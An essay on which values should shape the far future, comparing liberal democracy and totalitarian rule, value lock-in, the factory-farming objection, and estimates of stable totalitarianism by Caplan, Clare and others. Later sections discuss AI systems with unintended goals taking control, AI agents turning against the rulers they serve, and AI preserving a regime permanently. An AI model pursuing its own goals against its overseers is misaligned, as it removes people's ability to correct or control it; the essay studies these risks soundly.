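# Which values should shape the long-term future: liberal democracy, totalitarian control and the moral circle

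## The question, and the terms needed to discuss it

Some philosophers think that the values that come to dominate over the next few decades or centuries could last for thousands of years, or as long as civilisation does. If so, people alive now have some influence over a choice that later generations may be unable to undo. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that events this century might decide whether the ruling values are "authoritarian or egalitarian, benevolent or sadistic, exploratory or rigid" (quoted in the economist Robin Hanson's review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on the blog Overcoming Bias).

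Many who take seriously the question of which values should shape the long-term future favour some version of liberalism, with many ways of life side by side, wide personal freedom, equal standing, and governments that people can vote out. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib defend markets and democracy as the right institutions even for a civilisation spread across space, and they observe that writers on the far future rarely recommend openly illiberal policies. A common argument for liberalism is that free societies can notice and undo their moral mistakes. The main doubt about this argument comes from factory farming, the practice of raising animals indoors at high density to minimise the cost of meat, eggs and milk. Liberal democracies have let it grow, which suggests that they may not correct wrongs done to those whose interests they don't count.

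### Longtermism and expected value

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Plant's *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future* sets out the three premises of MacAskill's case for it: people who do not exist yet matter morally, there may be a great many of them, and present actions can improve their lives. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett, 2023) reports an estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> future people if humanity never leaves Earth, or about ten thousand for each person alive today, but advises treating such figures with great caution. It also distinguishes weak longtermism, on which the long-term future is one key priority among others, from strong longtermism, on which it is the key priority. The debate over liberal values requires only weak longtermism about institutions, the view that people judging a constitution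 or a form of government should give real weight to its likely effects over the very long run.

Because the far future is uncertain, longtermists usually compare options by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Goldstein and Salib give an example with invented numbers. Suppose a small group with good morals could try to seize power, end democracy and steer society indefinitely. The attempt has a 20% chance of working, and if it works, the resulting society is worth 50% of the best that is physically possible. Keeping markets and democracy yields 45% for certain. If a failed takeover is worth zero, the attempt has an expected value of 0.2 × 50 = 10, compared with 45 for the liberal option. The group would need a 90% chance of success to match the liberal option, and a higher chance if failure tends to leave behind something worse than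 nothing. Schmidt and Barrett use "expected" more loosely, to include decision rules that are averse to risk or that discount tiny probabilities. A risk-averse rule would favour the certain 45 even more strongly.

### Outcomes, values and institutions

Asking what should shape the future combines at least three questions: which states of the world would be best, what people ought to care about, and which institutions are most likely to lead to good outcomes. Equality could be an answer to any of them. Someone may think that the best world is one in which everybody has an equal share, that people ought to regard one another as equals, or that one person, one vote tends to produce good laws. A person can consistently believe any one of these and reject the other two.

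Goldstein and Salib argue almost entirely about institutions. Reasonable people will keep disagreeing about whether the best outcome is endless pleasure, a life of stern virtue or something nobody has thought of, but it may still be possible to say which institutions tend to do well. They treat the question of which values should prevail as part of the question about outcomes. It should be discussed separately, because people disagree about how much it matters. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom they cite, assumes that a good future requires that agents who care about good things hold at least some power. Goldstein and Salib disagree. They think a society could go well even if its members were not especially good, because markets lead selfish people to make what other people want.

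They admit that this reply relies on treating welfare as the satisfaction of preferences. If welfare consists in something else, such as pleasure or friendship, a society with permanently bad values is more worrying. MacAskill puts much more weight on values. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he says which values persist matters far more than whether a particular ruler or regime does.

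The liberal argument about the far future involves all three questions. It holds that free institutions lead to better values and that better values lead to better outcomes. A critic could dispute either claim.

### Kinds of regime

Liberal democracy is government by competitive elections, limited by individual rights, courts and divided powers. An authoritarian regime concentrates power in one leader or party. A totalitarian regime is an authoritarian regime that also seeks complete ideological control and leaves almost no private life, while other authoritarian regimes leave some of it alone.

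The middle category owes most to Juan Linz, a Spanish political sociologist who in 1964 used Franco's Spain to describe a kind of rule that was neither democratic nor totalitarian. Franco's power looked absolute, but, as Brooker notes in *Non Democratic Regimes*, the Catholic Church stayed independent of the regime and kept some political influence. Linz and Stepan, in *Modern Nondemocratic Regimes*, compare the types on four features:

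| | Democracy | Authoritarian regime | Totalitarian regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent groups | Many, with legal protection | Some, often older than the regime | Almost none |
| Ideology | Commitment to citizenship and fair procedure | A loose mentality, no elaborate doctrine | An elaborate doctrine that promises a utopia |
| Mass participation | Voluntary, through parties and associations | Little, except in some periods | Extensive, through compulsory organisations |
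| Limits on leaders | Elections and a constitution | Vague on paper, fairly predictable in practice | Undefined and unpredictable |

These can conveniently be placed on a line from open to closed societies, and regimes do move along it. Linz, in *Further Reflections on Totalitarian and Authoritarian Regimes*, quotes the historian François Furet's remark that Nazi Germany was less totalitarian in 1937 than in 1942. But Linz distrusted the line. Urruchúa (2025), in *Democracia, autoritarismo y totalitarismo*, quotes his complaint that post-war scholars treated democracy and totalitarianism as opposite poles and then strained to fit every regime to one or the other. He thought authoritarian rule had its own logic and could be stable for a long time. He defined totalitarianism by whether a regime organises political life and society completely, not by the number of its victims, and he thought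 Castro's Cuba had the basic elements even though its terror never reached the Soviet scale.

Totalitarian regimes are also rare. Using yearly ratings of political rights and civil liberties from 1978 to 1987, Linz and Stepan counted 125 countries that were not established democracies. Only nine of them received the worst possible score every year. If only those nine could be totalitarian, the other 116 would all be classed as "authoritarian". Linz and Stepan thought this grouping far too crude and proposed two more types. A statistical comparison of democracies with "autocracies" is therefore mostly a comparison with authoritarian regimes, and its results may not apply to totalitarian ones.

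The "liberal" and "democratic" parts of liberal democracy can also exist separately. Elections give power to majorities, while rights and courts limit what majorities can do with it. Goldstein and Salib give the example of the US Bill of Rights, which puts some decisions beyond the reach of ordinary lawmaking. Many countries hold competitive elections but protect their citizens' rights only weakly. Linz reports that there were 117 electoral democracies at the beginning of 1998, of which only 81 were rated "free" by Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties. He objected to calling the worst of the others "illiberal democracies" because, in his view, they were not democracies, and he suggested "electoral authoritarianism" instead.

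By one definition, a country can also count as democratic while many of the people who live under its laws cannot vote. The definition, which Urruchúa quotes from Linz, requires regular and peaceful competition for power, without the forcible exclusion of any significant part of the population. Linz meant it to cover nineteenth-century states that denied some groups the vote, as long as politicians really competed for the support of those who had it.

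### Lock-in and moral patients

Value lock-in is an event after which one set of values governs the future for an extremely long time or permanently. Some definitions are stricter. The EA Forum's entry *Value lock-in*, for example, describes a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered". In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill thinks that emphasizing the impossibility of change misses some of the most important cases, such as rulers who could change their minds but never do.

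He prefers a definition of lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Before a lock-in event, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it. This definition makes lock-in a matter of degree and doesn't specify how it comes about. Hanson, on Overcoming Bias, separates two routes that he thinks MacAskill treats as one. One power with stable values might take over the world and forbid deviation, or long competition between many parties might leave only the values that compete best. A permanent dictatorship is the most vivid case, but a democracy could also lock in its values under this definition.

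A moral patient is a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake. A newborn baby is one, even though nobody would hold it responsible for anything. The disputed candidates are various kinds of animals, as well as digital minds, which are possible future computer-based beings that could have experiences or interests. A society's moral circle is the set of beings whose interests it takes into account for their own sake, which may differ from the set of moral patients. If pigs are moral patients, a society that treats them as machinery is making a mistake, even if nobody in it realizes this.

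### The argument and the objection

The argument for liberal values runs as follows.

1. Some of the moral values people hold today are probably mistaken, in ways they cannot yet see.
2. Free societies are better than closed ones at finding and correcting such mistakes.
3. The values that prevail in the coming decades or centuries may last for a very long time.
4. So a future that free societies shape offers a better prospect, in expected value, than one that closed societies shape.

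Premise 2 is about self-correction, a society's capacity to detect that a policy or moral belief is wrong and to reverse it without violence. Goldstein and Salib describe how this works for policy. Voters who do not know the best policy in advance can still notice that things are going badly and vote the government out. They add that this becomes more valuable as the future grows more uncertain and as bad rulers become harder to dislodge. The argument above extends this reasoning from policies to moral beliefs. Goldstein and Salib do not rely on that extension, and they doubt that moral progress is especially important to their defence of liberalism. So someone could reject the argument and remain a liberal for other reasons.

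Premise 3 makes the question more important, but it also creates a problem for free societies. Self-correction is only useful while values can still change, so a free society that locked in its values would lose the advantage that premise 2 claims for it. The argument also depends on at least two background assumptions. One is that some standard makes a change in moral belief a correction and not merely a change. Another is that the advantage in self-correction outweighs any advantages closed societies might have elsewhere, for instance in preventing catastrophes.

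The moral circle objection has a similar form.

1. Most of the moral patients whom the future affects may have no voice: they cannot vote, protest, sue or spend money.
2. Free societies have not corrected the harm they do to such beings, and factory farming is the main example.
3. So the success of free societies in correcting other mistakes gives little reason to expect that they will correct the ones that may matter most.

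People who care about the far future raise this worry themselves. Krimsey titled a 2025 post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, "If We Can't End Factory Farming, Can We Really Shape the Far Future?"

Longtermists are familiar with the problem of lacking a voice, because future people lack one too. In *Future People Count* (2022), MacAskill told Publishers Weekly that future generations have no say in present decisions, and Schmidt and Barrett make the same point about politics and markets. But future humans born into a democracy can expect to vote in it one day and reverse at least some of what their ancestors did, whereas a hen will never do either. Digital minds might fall somewhere in between. Goldstein and Salib think that AI agents with their own goals could take part in elections under special rules, such as a cap on their total share of the vote.

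The objection is to premise 2 of the liberal argument, which compares free societies with closed ones. If closed societies treat voiceless beings just as badly, free societies keep whatever advantage they have in correcting mistakes about humans, and the conclusion still holds, though that advantage may be small next to everything else at stake. To overturn the conclusion on these grounds, a critic would have to show that some closed society would treat those beings better, by enough to make up for what it does to people. A more modest critic could accept that liberal democracy is the best regime available and still deny that it is good enough to be trusted with a permanent decision.

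## Totalitarian control and whether it could last for ever

A totalitarian regime that never fell would be among the worst forms of value lock-in, because it would impose bad values and remove any means of correcting them. Most past totalitarian regimes lasted only a few decades. How reassuring this is about the far future depends on whether totalitarian rule is inherently short-lived or the world has just been lucky.

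### Why bad news does not reach the top

The economist Bryan Caplan considers whether totalitarian control could last for ever in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). By his account, totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and only a small part of this violence was necessary to keep them in power. He argues that most of it was meant to turn people with ordinary selfish concerns into willing servants of their rulers.

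People's fear of reporting bad news under such a regime may matter just as much for the long run. Someone who warns of a coming disaster implies that the leaders have made a mistake, which is close to dissent and therefore to disloyalty. Caplan points out that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was planning to invade the Soviet Union, and that Hitler ensured his own defeat by declaring war on the United States. These blunders happened partly because one man's quirks could decide the fate of millions, but Caplan thinks fear of speaking up made them worse.

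The official ideology adds to the problem when it rules out error. Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, declared that "the Führer is always right", and the Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia for four years and killed about a quarter of its people, had a slogan that their organisation could not make mistakes. Under an authoritarian ruler, people can at least admit in some churches, businesses and families that things are going badly. Totalitarian rulers control private life too, so nobody dares to point out a mistake, which is the first step in correcting it.

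Caplan does not compare these blunders with the warnings that democracies have ignored, so his examples illustrate the mechanism but don't show how large its effect is. He also cautions against overstating the point, since Stalin got nuclear weapons very quickly by making them the overriding priority of the Soviet economy. Overall, Caplan thinks totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee disasters but in some ways better equipped to deal with the ones they take seriously.

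### Mass violence since 1800

David Althaus and several co-authors have tried to measure how much mass violence each kind of regime has caused. They found 116 intentional mass killings since 1800 with more than 100,000 deaths each, and 266 million deaths in total. To compare regimes, they kept only the events with more than 500,000 deaths, which account for 253 million of the total. They classified each event by who was responsible (a totalitarian regime, an authoritarian regime, a democracy or a group outside government) and by whether a fanatical ideology drove the killing.

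By their count, totalitarian regimes caused 153 million of these deaths, or 60%, and authoritarian regimes caused 76 million, or 30%. Democracies caused less than 3%. Fanatics of all kinds were responsible for 174 million deaths, almost 80% of them under totalitarian regimes. Althaus and co-authors think fanaticism usually comes before totalitarian rule. Hitler set out his racial theories and called for violence in *Mein Kampf* years before he had any power, and someone who believes that much of humanity is irredeemably evil has an obvious reason to oppose equal rights and free elections.

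The authors stress that they are not historians and are unsure about many of their classifications. They left out famines that rulers caused unintentionally, which excludes about 30 million deaths in Mao's Great Leap Forward and 25 to 30 million in British India. They included the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s because there is evidence that Stalin deliberately made it worse. For three nineteenth-century events with poor records, such as the Taiping Rebellion in China, they counted deaths from hunger and disease as well as violence. Adding both sets of excluded deaths, at 30 million each, and treating Britain as a democracy would lower the totalitarian share only slightly, to about 58%, but could raise the democratic share from under 3% to as much as 12%.

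These shares also don't adjust for how common each type of regime was. V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy, classifies every country before 1849 as autocratic, so by its measure there were no democracies in the first half-century of the period. That weakens the contrast between democracies and authoritarian regimes, though not the case against totalitarian regimes, which have always been rare. But the ten worst events account for 68% of the 266 million deaths, so the figures depend heavily on a few rulers, above all Hitler, Stalin and Mao. One more or one fewer such ruler would have changed the result a lot.

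A count of deaths misses other harms. North Korea has caused "only" a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades, but most of its 26 million people live in misery. Althaus and co-authors also left animals out of the count for methodological and pragmatic reasons, though they call factory farming arguably the largest moral catastrophe of our time. The data are good evidence that totalitarian regimes have been much worse for people than democracies have, but they don't show which regimes are worse for animals.

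### Why these regimes have ended

Foreign armies ended several totalitarian regimes, including Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge. Caplan sees no sign that Nazi rule would have collapsed by itself. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy. Caplan thinks Hitler would have ruled for life if he had listened to them.

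Totalitarian rule in the Soviet Union and China weakened after changes of leader. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, but their successors did not want to rule in the same way. Nikita Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers and made it the party's official view that Stalin had been a tyrant, which demoralised committed communists everywhere. The colleagues who later removed him stopped public discussion of the party's mistakes, but they did not bring back mass murder. As the leadership aged, it became hard to find a reliable veteran of the Stalin years. In 1985 the party chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms escalated until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. China changed faster. After Mao's death in 1976, Deng Xiaoping reduced the role of ideology in daily life and in effect privatised farming, and the country went from totalitarian to authoritarian.

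Caplan thinks these systems fell because new leaders were no longer willing to accept the loss of lives and wealth. Many people in the West blame economic failure instead, but communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and the reforms started when conditions were comparatively good.

The economy still plays a part in his explanation. Senior officials were especially likely to see other countries for themselves, and they could tell that people in freer ones were richer and happier. Many lost faith in their own system. Poverty therefore threatened the regime only indirectly, through comparison with richer neighbours.

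Totalitarian rulers face a dilemma. If they cut their country off from the world, as North Korea and communist Albania did, they keep foreign ideas away from future leaders but fall behind other countries. Eventually their neighbours may be strong enough to remove them at little risk. If they stay open enough to keep up, the next generation of leaders will see demoralising comparisons between their country and others. Authoritarian rulers face a much milder version of the problem, because many provide a reasonable standard of living. Caplan notes that authoritarian rule has historically been quite durable.

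He admits that all this rests on very few cases. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell together, so their collapse counts as roughly one observation.

### What technology and world government could change

If Caplan is right about succession, better surveillance of the public would not make totalitarian rule last much longer. The Soviet leaders after Stalin kept a whole country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The people who endangered the regime were secret sceptics inside the party, and Caplan worries most about technologies that could find them or prevent them from being born. A regime might scan the brains of its officials, develop drugs that make people docile, or use genetic tests to keep independent-minded people out of the party. It might even breed loyal citizens. Life extension could solve the succession problem by keeping the same ruler in good health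 for ever. Caplan thinks that with such treatment Stalin and Mao might well still be in power.

He accepts that technology has often worked against such regimes. Photocopiers and fax machines helped people behind the Iron Curtain learn about the outside world and organise. He also thinks drugs or genetic engineering might make totalitarian rule less violent, since rulers would have less need to terrorise people who already wanted to obey.

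World government would remove the other limit on these regimes, the existence of freer neighbours. Officials of a totalitarian world state would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible. The state could not borrow ideas from abroad, but it would not need to, because no rival could overtake it. It could even choose to stagnate, since a ban on all change is easier to apply than a ban on only dangerous changes. Caplan thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in Orwell's *1984*, would be nearly as stable, although one of them might break up and a fragment might then liberalise.

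Caplan does not expect anyone to set up a totalitarian world government directly. He thinks countries might merge slowly and peacefully, as in the European Union, or hand power to a central body that promises to deal with threats such as environmental collapse. Such a government would begin as a democracy and might later decay. He therefore disagrees with anyone who wants a benevolent central power to protect humanity from catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the book's editors, suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect people better than the present system does. Bostrom also raised the possibility that a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could subjugate the others. Caplan answered that, because of modern communications, the first country would be very unlikely to keep its breakthrough to itself for long enough.

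He then gives his probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand:

| What happens | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| No further assumption | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
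| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

These figures are guesses, as he says, but they show what his argument depends on. The risk varies by a factor of about three depending on who controls genetic screening, and by a factor of 250 depending on the number of countries. His overall figure of 5% also implies that he thinks political unification is fairly likely. If the last two rows were the only possibilities, he would have to think there was about a 20% chance of the world's countries becoming one. Someone who finds that implausible should expect a much lower risk.

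### How advanced AI could preserve an institution's goals

Caplan wrote before most people took advanced AI seriously as a tool of government. AI is central to the more recent *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), which claims that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

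The argument starts with how an institution could keep a record of its goals. A written constitution is short, and later generations have to interpret it. With AGI, an institution could store entire minds, either emulations of human brains or newly designed AI systems, and ask them about situations that the founders never imagined. Digital error correction makes this record extremely durable by storing extra information with the data, so that a computer can detect and repair small errors before they build up. If copies were kept in many places, no local accident could destroy them all.

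The institution also needs staff who will act on the goals. Today it has to employ people, who also want other things, such as status or survival. AI systems could do all the work instead, but this requires knowing how to give an AI system the intended goals and check that it has them. Finnveden and colleagues say this problem is still unsolved. They expect that enough time and effort would solve it, because developers can test AI systems in thousands of simulated situations and may learn to read their thoughts directly. They think that if the problem stays unsolved and companies keep building more powerful systems anyway, the world will probably end up run by AI systems with unintended goals rather than return to ordinary politics.

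Even well-designed systems might change as they learn. Humans seem to store their values in habits and intuitions that new experiences can shift, and AI systems may turn out to be similar. For important decisions, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system, which has had no chance to drift, and give it only the information it needs. It could also brief several copies in different ways and let them discuss the answer, or take a majority vote among many systems. If each of eleven systems had an independent 10% chance of misjudging a question, a majority would misjudge it only about once in 3,400 times. But voting reduces only random errors, so adding more systems doesn't help if they all tend to make the same mistake.

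An institution that was still worried could deliberately give up self-correction by forbidding its systems to think about anything that might change their values. At the extreme, it could stop all progress in philosophy or technology.

Finally, the institution has to survive. Finnveden and colleagues assume here that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then build loyal AI systems that far outnumber everyone else, and watch other people closely enough to stop them from making weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or escaping into space. Natural disasters rarely threaten the whole planet, and a well-prepared institution could live through years without sunlight if it had other sources of energy. They think only a more powerful alien civilisation, the exhaustion of usable resources or a universe-wide physical event could then end it.

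This would remove each of Caplan's limits on totalitarian rule. AI systems do not have to die, so the regime would not need a succession. They could also replace the officials, some of whom used to be secret sceptics. And a dominant institution has no neighbours strong enough to threaten it.

Finnveden and colleagues say they are arguing about what is feasible, not what is likely. Perhaps almost nobody would want to build an institution that they could not later change. They also allow that any institution willing to keep doing philosophy might end up with much the same values, whatever its starting point. In that case, only institutions that refused to think further could lock in a wide range of different goals. One example they give of a goal that an institution could preserve is making sure that future decisions are always democratic.

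### Clare's estimate

Stephen Clare tried to estimate the risk in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with a large social impact. He has published two versions of the calculation. Both multiply three probabilities, each of which assumes that the previous steps have happened.

| Step | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 10%: someone invents an AI system that gives its owner a decisive edge over rivals | 25%: new technology makes permanent rule technically possible |
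| Ruler | 3%: a totalitarian state gets it first, or the state that gets it first becomes totalitarian | 25%: a leader or group tries to use it to make their rule permanent |
| Success | 1%: the state makes its rule permanent | 5%: they gain a decisive advantage and make their rule permanent |
| Result | 0.003%, or about 1 in 30,000 | 0.3%, or about 1 in 330 |

Readers objected that the estimate in the first version was far too low, and one asked whether a regime needs a decisive edge in AI from the start. Clare's article now describes a case in which it does not. The government of one large country could buy, copy or steal tools others had invented and use them to control its own population for ever. That could be disastrous for a large part of humanity without ruining the whole future. Caplan's doubt about first movers is a reason for a lower estimate. If nobody can keep a breakthrough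 to themselves, 10% may be too high for the chance of a decisive edge.

Some critics also think the 3% looks low, because the first owner of the technology might be a democracy or a company. Clare's figure includes a state that turns totalitarian after getting the technology, but not a company that takes over a state. The large number of autocracies does not by itself show that 3% is wrong. About half the world's countries are autocracies by V-Dem's classification, and a fifth are closed autocracies, in which citizens cannot vote for party leaders or legislators. But few autocracies are totalitarian, and fewer still could be the first to develop the technology.

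The 1% figure is the hardest to defend. It applies to a totalitarian state that already has a decisive edge over everyone else, and Finnveden and colleagues think an institution in a similar situation probably could last. Clare expects such a regime to fail mainly because of severe technical problems and strong resistance, since every other country would have a reason to oppose it. Althaus is less confident about the resistance. Autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s, and as Russia, China, Iran and North Korea seem to be doing to some extent now. Democracies might also decide that stopping such a regime was not worth it.

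Althaus agrees that a totalitarian regime is very unlikely to control all or most of the future, but thinks the chance of one controlling a significant part of it is much higher, perhaps more than 1%. Autocracies produce roughly 20 to 25% of the world's output, and a naive projection would give them a similar share of the future. This assumes that they never reform, which Caplan's history gives some reason to doubt, since both the Soviet Union and China softened after a change of leader. But advanced AI might make such changes rarer.

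A notice on the forum version of 80,000 Hours' article *Stable totalitarianism* mentions updates in response to feedback. The current estimate of 0.3% is about a hundred times the original, which gives some idea of how uncertain both are. It covers roughly the next century, so it isn't directly comparable with Caplan's 5%. If the risk stayed at 0.3% per century for a thousand years, it would add up to about 3%. That is surprisingly close to Caplan's figure, although the two methods have little in common and there is no particular reason to expect the risk to stay constant.

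### Miller's evolutionary objection

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, doubts that it makes sense to call any totalitarian regime "permanent". In *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, he argues that a permanent regime would have to prevent any biological change in its subjects over tens of thousands of generations. As long as people reproduce with some genetic variation, traits that help them have more children under the regime will spread, and these may include a better ability to resist or evade it. The rulers would change too. A dictator may want his family to rule for ever, but chance, bad marriages and the reshuffling of genes usually spoil such plans within a few generations.

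Other people in the discussion replied that technology could outpace evolution. A regime might engineer its subjects to be docile, or sterilise everyone and decide who could have children. It might read minds so well that slow biological changes made no difference. An immortal ruler would not need heirs. One participant compared society to animal bodies, which have kept their cells under control for hundreds of millions of years, even though some cells become cancerous.

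Miller thought that some of this was feasible but asked why anyone would bother, since a ruler with such powerful technology could automate whatever he wanted done and would have little use for obedient servants. This is a good objection if the ruler wants labour or wealth, but a weaker one if he wants people to believe in something, or to suffer for not believing in it. Althaus has collected survey evidence that some people hold such values.

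Miller argued that the objection also applies to a regime run by AI, even though AI systems need not reproduce. If the AI system has fixed values, it will be rigid, and the people it oppresses will eventually find its weaknesses, much as gazelles would learn to escape from a cheetah that never evolved. If it can change its values in response, it may keep control, but its goals will no longer be permanent.

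I think he overlooks a third possibility.

The system could keep its goals fixed while changing its methods, as people do when they learn new ways to get what they have always wanted. The procedures that Finnveden and colleagues describe, such as consulting fresh copies of the original system, are meant to allow this. They admit that goals and learning may be hard to separate in practice, so the disagreement depends on a technical question that nobody can yet answer. Another participant pointed out that AI systems might develop so quickly that human evolution would make no difference to them, just as the evolution of other mammals makes little difference to humans.

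That comparison led to a discussion of factory farming. Someone suggested that humans already run a totalitarian state for farm animals and could probably do so for ever. Miller disagreed, arguing that people want the meat, not the suffering, and will eventually find a way to grow meat without animals. By the same reasoning, an AI system that exploited humans would sooner or later find something more efficient than using them. He concluded that the danger in that case would be extinction rather than permanent oppression.

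His objection is strongest against regimes that are supposed to last for millions of years. He asked for a plausible account of a regime that could last for more than a hundred generations, or about 2,500 years at 25 years per generation. Caplan's thousand-year regime would need to last for only forty generations. Evolution might eventually undermine it, but too late to help almost everyone who had lived under it.

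### Whether any institution could become dominant

Goldstein and Salib object to an earlier step in the argument, where Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. No such institution has ever existed, so Goldstein and Salib think lock-in is mainly a question about politics. Even if AI could perfectly preserve a dominant institution's goals, someone would first have to explain how the institution became dominant.

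They think this would be difficult in a world of liberal democracies. Elections, divided powers and individual rights exist partly to stop any one group from gaining that much control. Finnveden and colleagues imagine that most of the world's major powers might agree to create a permanent institution, perhaps as a compromise that gave each group some of what it wanted, with AI systems enforcing the deal. Goldstein and Salib see little reason for the powers to accept such a deal. People in liberal societies can already make binding agreements through contracts and legislation, and can choose how long these last. It isn't clear why they would want an agreement they could never revise.

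A government might not be able to rely on its AI systems, because AI agents might have their own goals and come into conflict with the rulers they served. If these agents were poor, they might demand a share of the wealth, as poor citizens have done in the past. New technology could also give ordinary people access to powerful weapons, making them a greater threat to rulers than they are now.

The failure of past empires to dominate the world is only weak evidence about what might happen after the arrival of a technology that no earlier state possessed, which is the situation Finnveden and colleagues describe. The possibility that AI systems would be disloyal is not very comforting either. If AI systems powerful enough to run a state had goals that their makers did not intend, humans might lose control to them altogether, which Finnveden and colleagues expect to happen if nobody learns to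 align AI.

The argument about democratic safeguards is better, but it is explicitly about AGI that emerges in liberal democracies. It offers less protection if an autocracy develops the technology first, or if someone uses it to overthrow a democracy from within, which is one of the routes on Clare's list. It also doesn't rule out his case of a single country under permanent control, which would not require dominating any other country. If Caplan is right that seeing freer and richer countries did more than anything else to soften totalitarian rule, the survival of free societies elsewhere would be the best hope for that country's people, unless the regime had already handed government over to machines that such comparisons could not demoralise.

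## Plurality, freedom and equality as values for the far future

Almost nobody wants a permanent totalitarian state, but that doesn't settle what to want instead. Liberals usually answer with plurality, freedom and equality. Each of these might be good in itself or good for its effects, and the difference matters over long periods. For instance, if freedom is only a means to prosperity, people have no reason to prefer it once an unfree society becomes just as prosperous.

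### Plurality

A society is plural if people with different values and ways of life live side by side and no group can force the others to conform. Some people would regret the loss of this variety for its own sake, as they might regret the loss of a language, but most defences of plurality rest on its benefits to people.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave the best-known argument for the freedom to live in different ways. He argued that nobody knows in advance which ways of life are best, so people should be free to try different ones, and others can see how these "experiments in living" turn out. In *The Freedom of Future People* (2023), the philosopher Andreas Schmidt compares such experiments with basic research. Research that rarely produces results is of little use to someone who needs an answer next year, but it may be worthwhile for a civilisation that has thousands of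 years to use the results.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that people who think carefully and in good faith under free institutions will keep reaching different conclusions about religion and morality, which he called reasonable pluralism. A state that imposed one doctrine would be coercing people for reasons they could reasonably reject, so he thought its basic laws should be justifiable to all reasonable citizens. His argument does not depend on anyone learning from the disagreement. Goldstein and Salib think compromise may become more important in the far future, because enhanced humans, emulated brains and AI systems could disagree about more things than people do now, and conflict between them could be more destructive.

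Plurality can also be a good hedge against being wrong about ethics, but in some cases it lowers the expected value of the future. Suppose that moral view A has a 60% chance of being right and view B has a 40% chance. A future devoted to the right view is worth 100, and one devoted to the wrong view is worth nothing. Giving the whole future to A has an expected value of 60. Dividing it equally between A and B guarantees 50, which is safer but worse in expectation.

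The division does better, with a value of 80, if half the resources are enough to get 80% of what is worth having. It also does better if people in the divided future can learn. If there is a 50% chance that they discover which view is right and all adopt it, the expected value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75. So anyone who defends plurality as a way to maximise expected value has to believe either that resources have diminishing returns or that free societies can find and undo their mistakes.

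The biggest worry about plurality is that it protects cruel ways of life. If a future devoted to the wrong view is worth −100 instead of zero, giving everything to view A has an expected value of 20. An equal division is worth zero, because the horrors in one half cancel the good in the other. Rawls has a partial answer, since he asked people to tolerate only reasonable doctrines, whose followers accept fair terms of cooperation with other free and equal citizens. That rules out slavery, but it is much less clear that it rules out cruelty to beings who are not citizens.

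MacAskill also wants to preserve many different values, mainly so that people can keep exploring and avoid locking in a mistake. In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), published on the blog Crooked Timber, the philosopher Eric Schliesser argues that this differs from accepting deep moral disagreement. MacAskill hopes for a future that is "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory", but many people are none of these things and do not want to be. A society that accepted deep disagreement would also tolerate closed-minded people, including those who think moral experiments are dangerous.

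Schliesser accepts that MacAskill means well and proposes nothing illegal. But he objects that longtermists act as partial legislators for humanity although neither the living nor the unborn have authorized them. He draws on the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who thinks people's basic interest is in not having to serve ends they find repugnant, and that this matters more than choosing their own ends. Schliesser expects people whose consciences longtermists ignore to become indignant and resist.

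This seems right about a movement that builds institutions or technologies dissenters cannot escape, but it is less convincing about one that only argues for its views. Benjamin Lay, the Quaker abolitionist whom MacAskill admires, did not have the slaveholders' consent either, and many of them no doubt found his aims repugnant.

### Freedom

Freedom can mean several things in politics. The simplest view, freedom as non-interference, is that people are free to do something if nobody else stops them. Schmidt and some other liberals add that people must also be able to do it. On their view, someone too poor to travel is not free to travel, even if every border is open. The republican tradition in political philosophy understands freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere with you, whether or not they use it. A slave whose master never gives orders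 suffers no interference, but the master still dominates him.

Schmidt argues that liberals should care about future freedom and that longtermists should be liberals. He treats freedom as having options, and his argument does not require freedom to be good in itself. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Ian Carter: people want options without knowing which ones they will use, just as they want money without knowing exactly what they will buy. Options are useful because people's tastes change more than they expect, and because people need to look around before they commit to a career or a partner. People also benefit from seeing what others choose.

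All of this will presumably be true of people born in a thousand years. In some ways it will matter more, because the faster societies change, the less anyone alive now can guess what later people will want. Germany's Constitutional Court used a similar idea when it ruled against the country's climate law in 2021. The court thought the law left so much of the emissions cuts until later that it would unfairly restrict people's freedom in the future.

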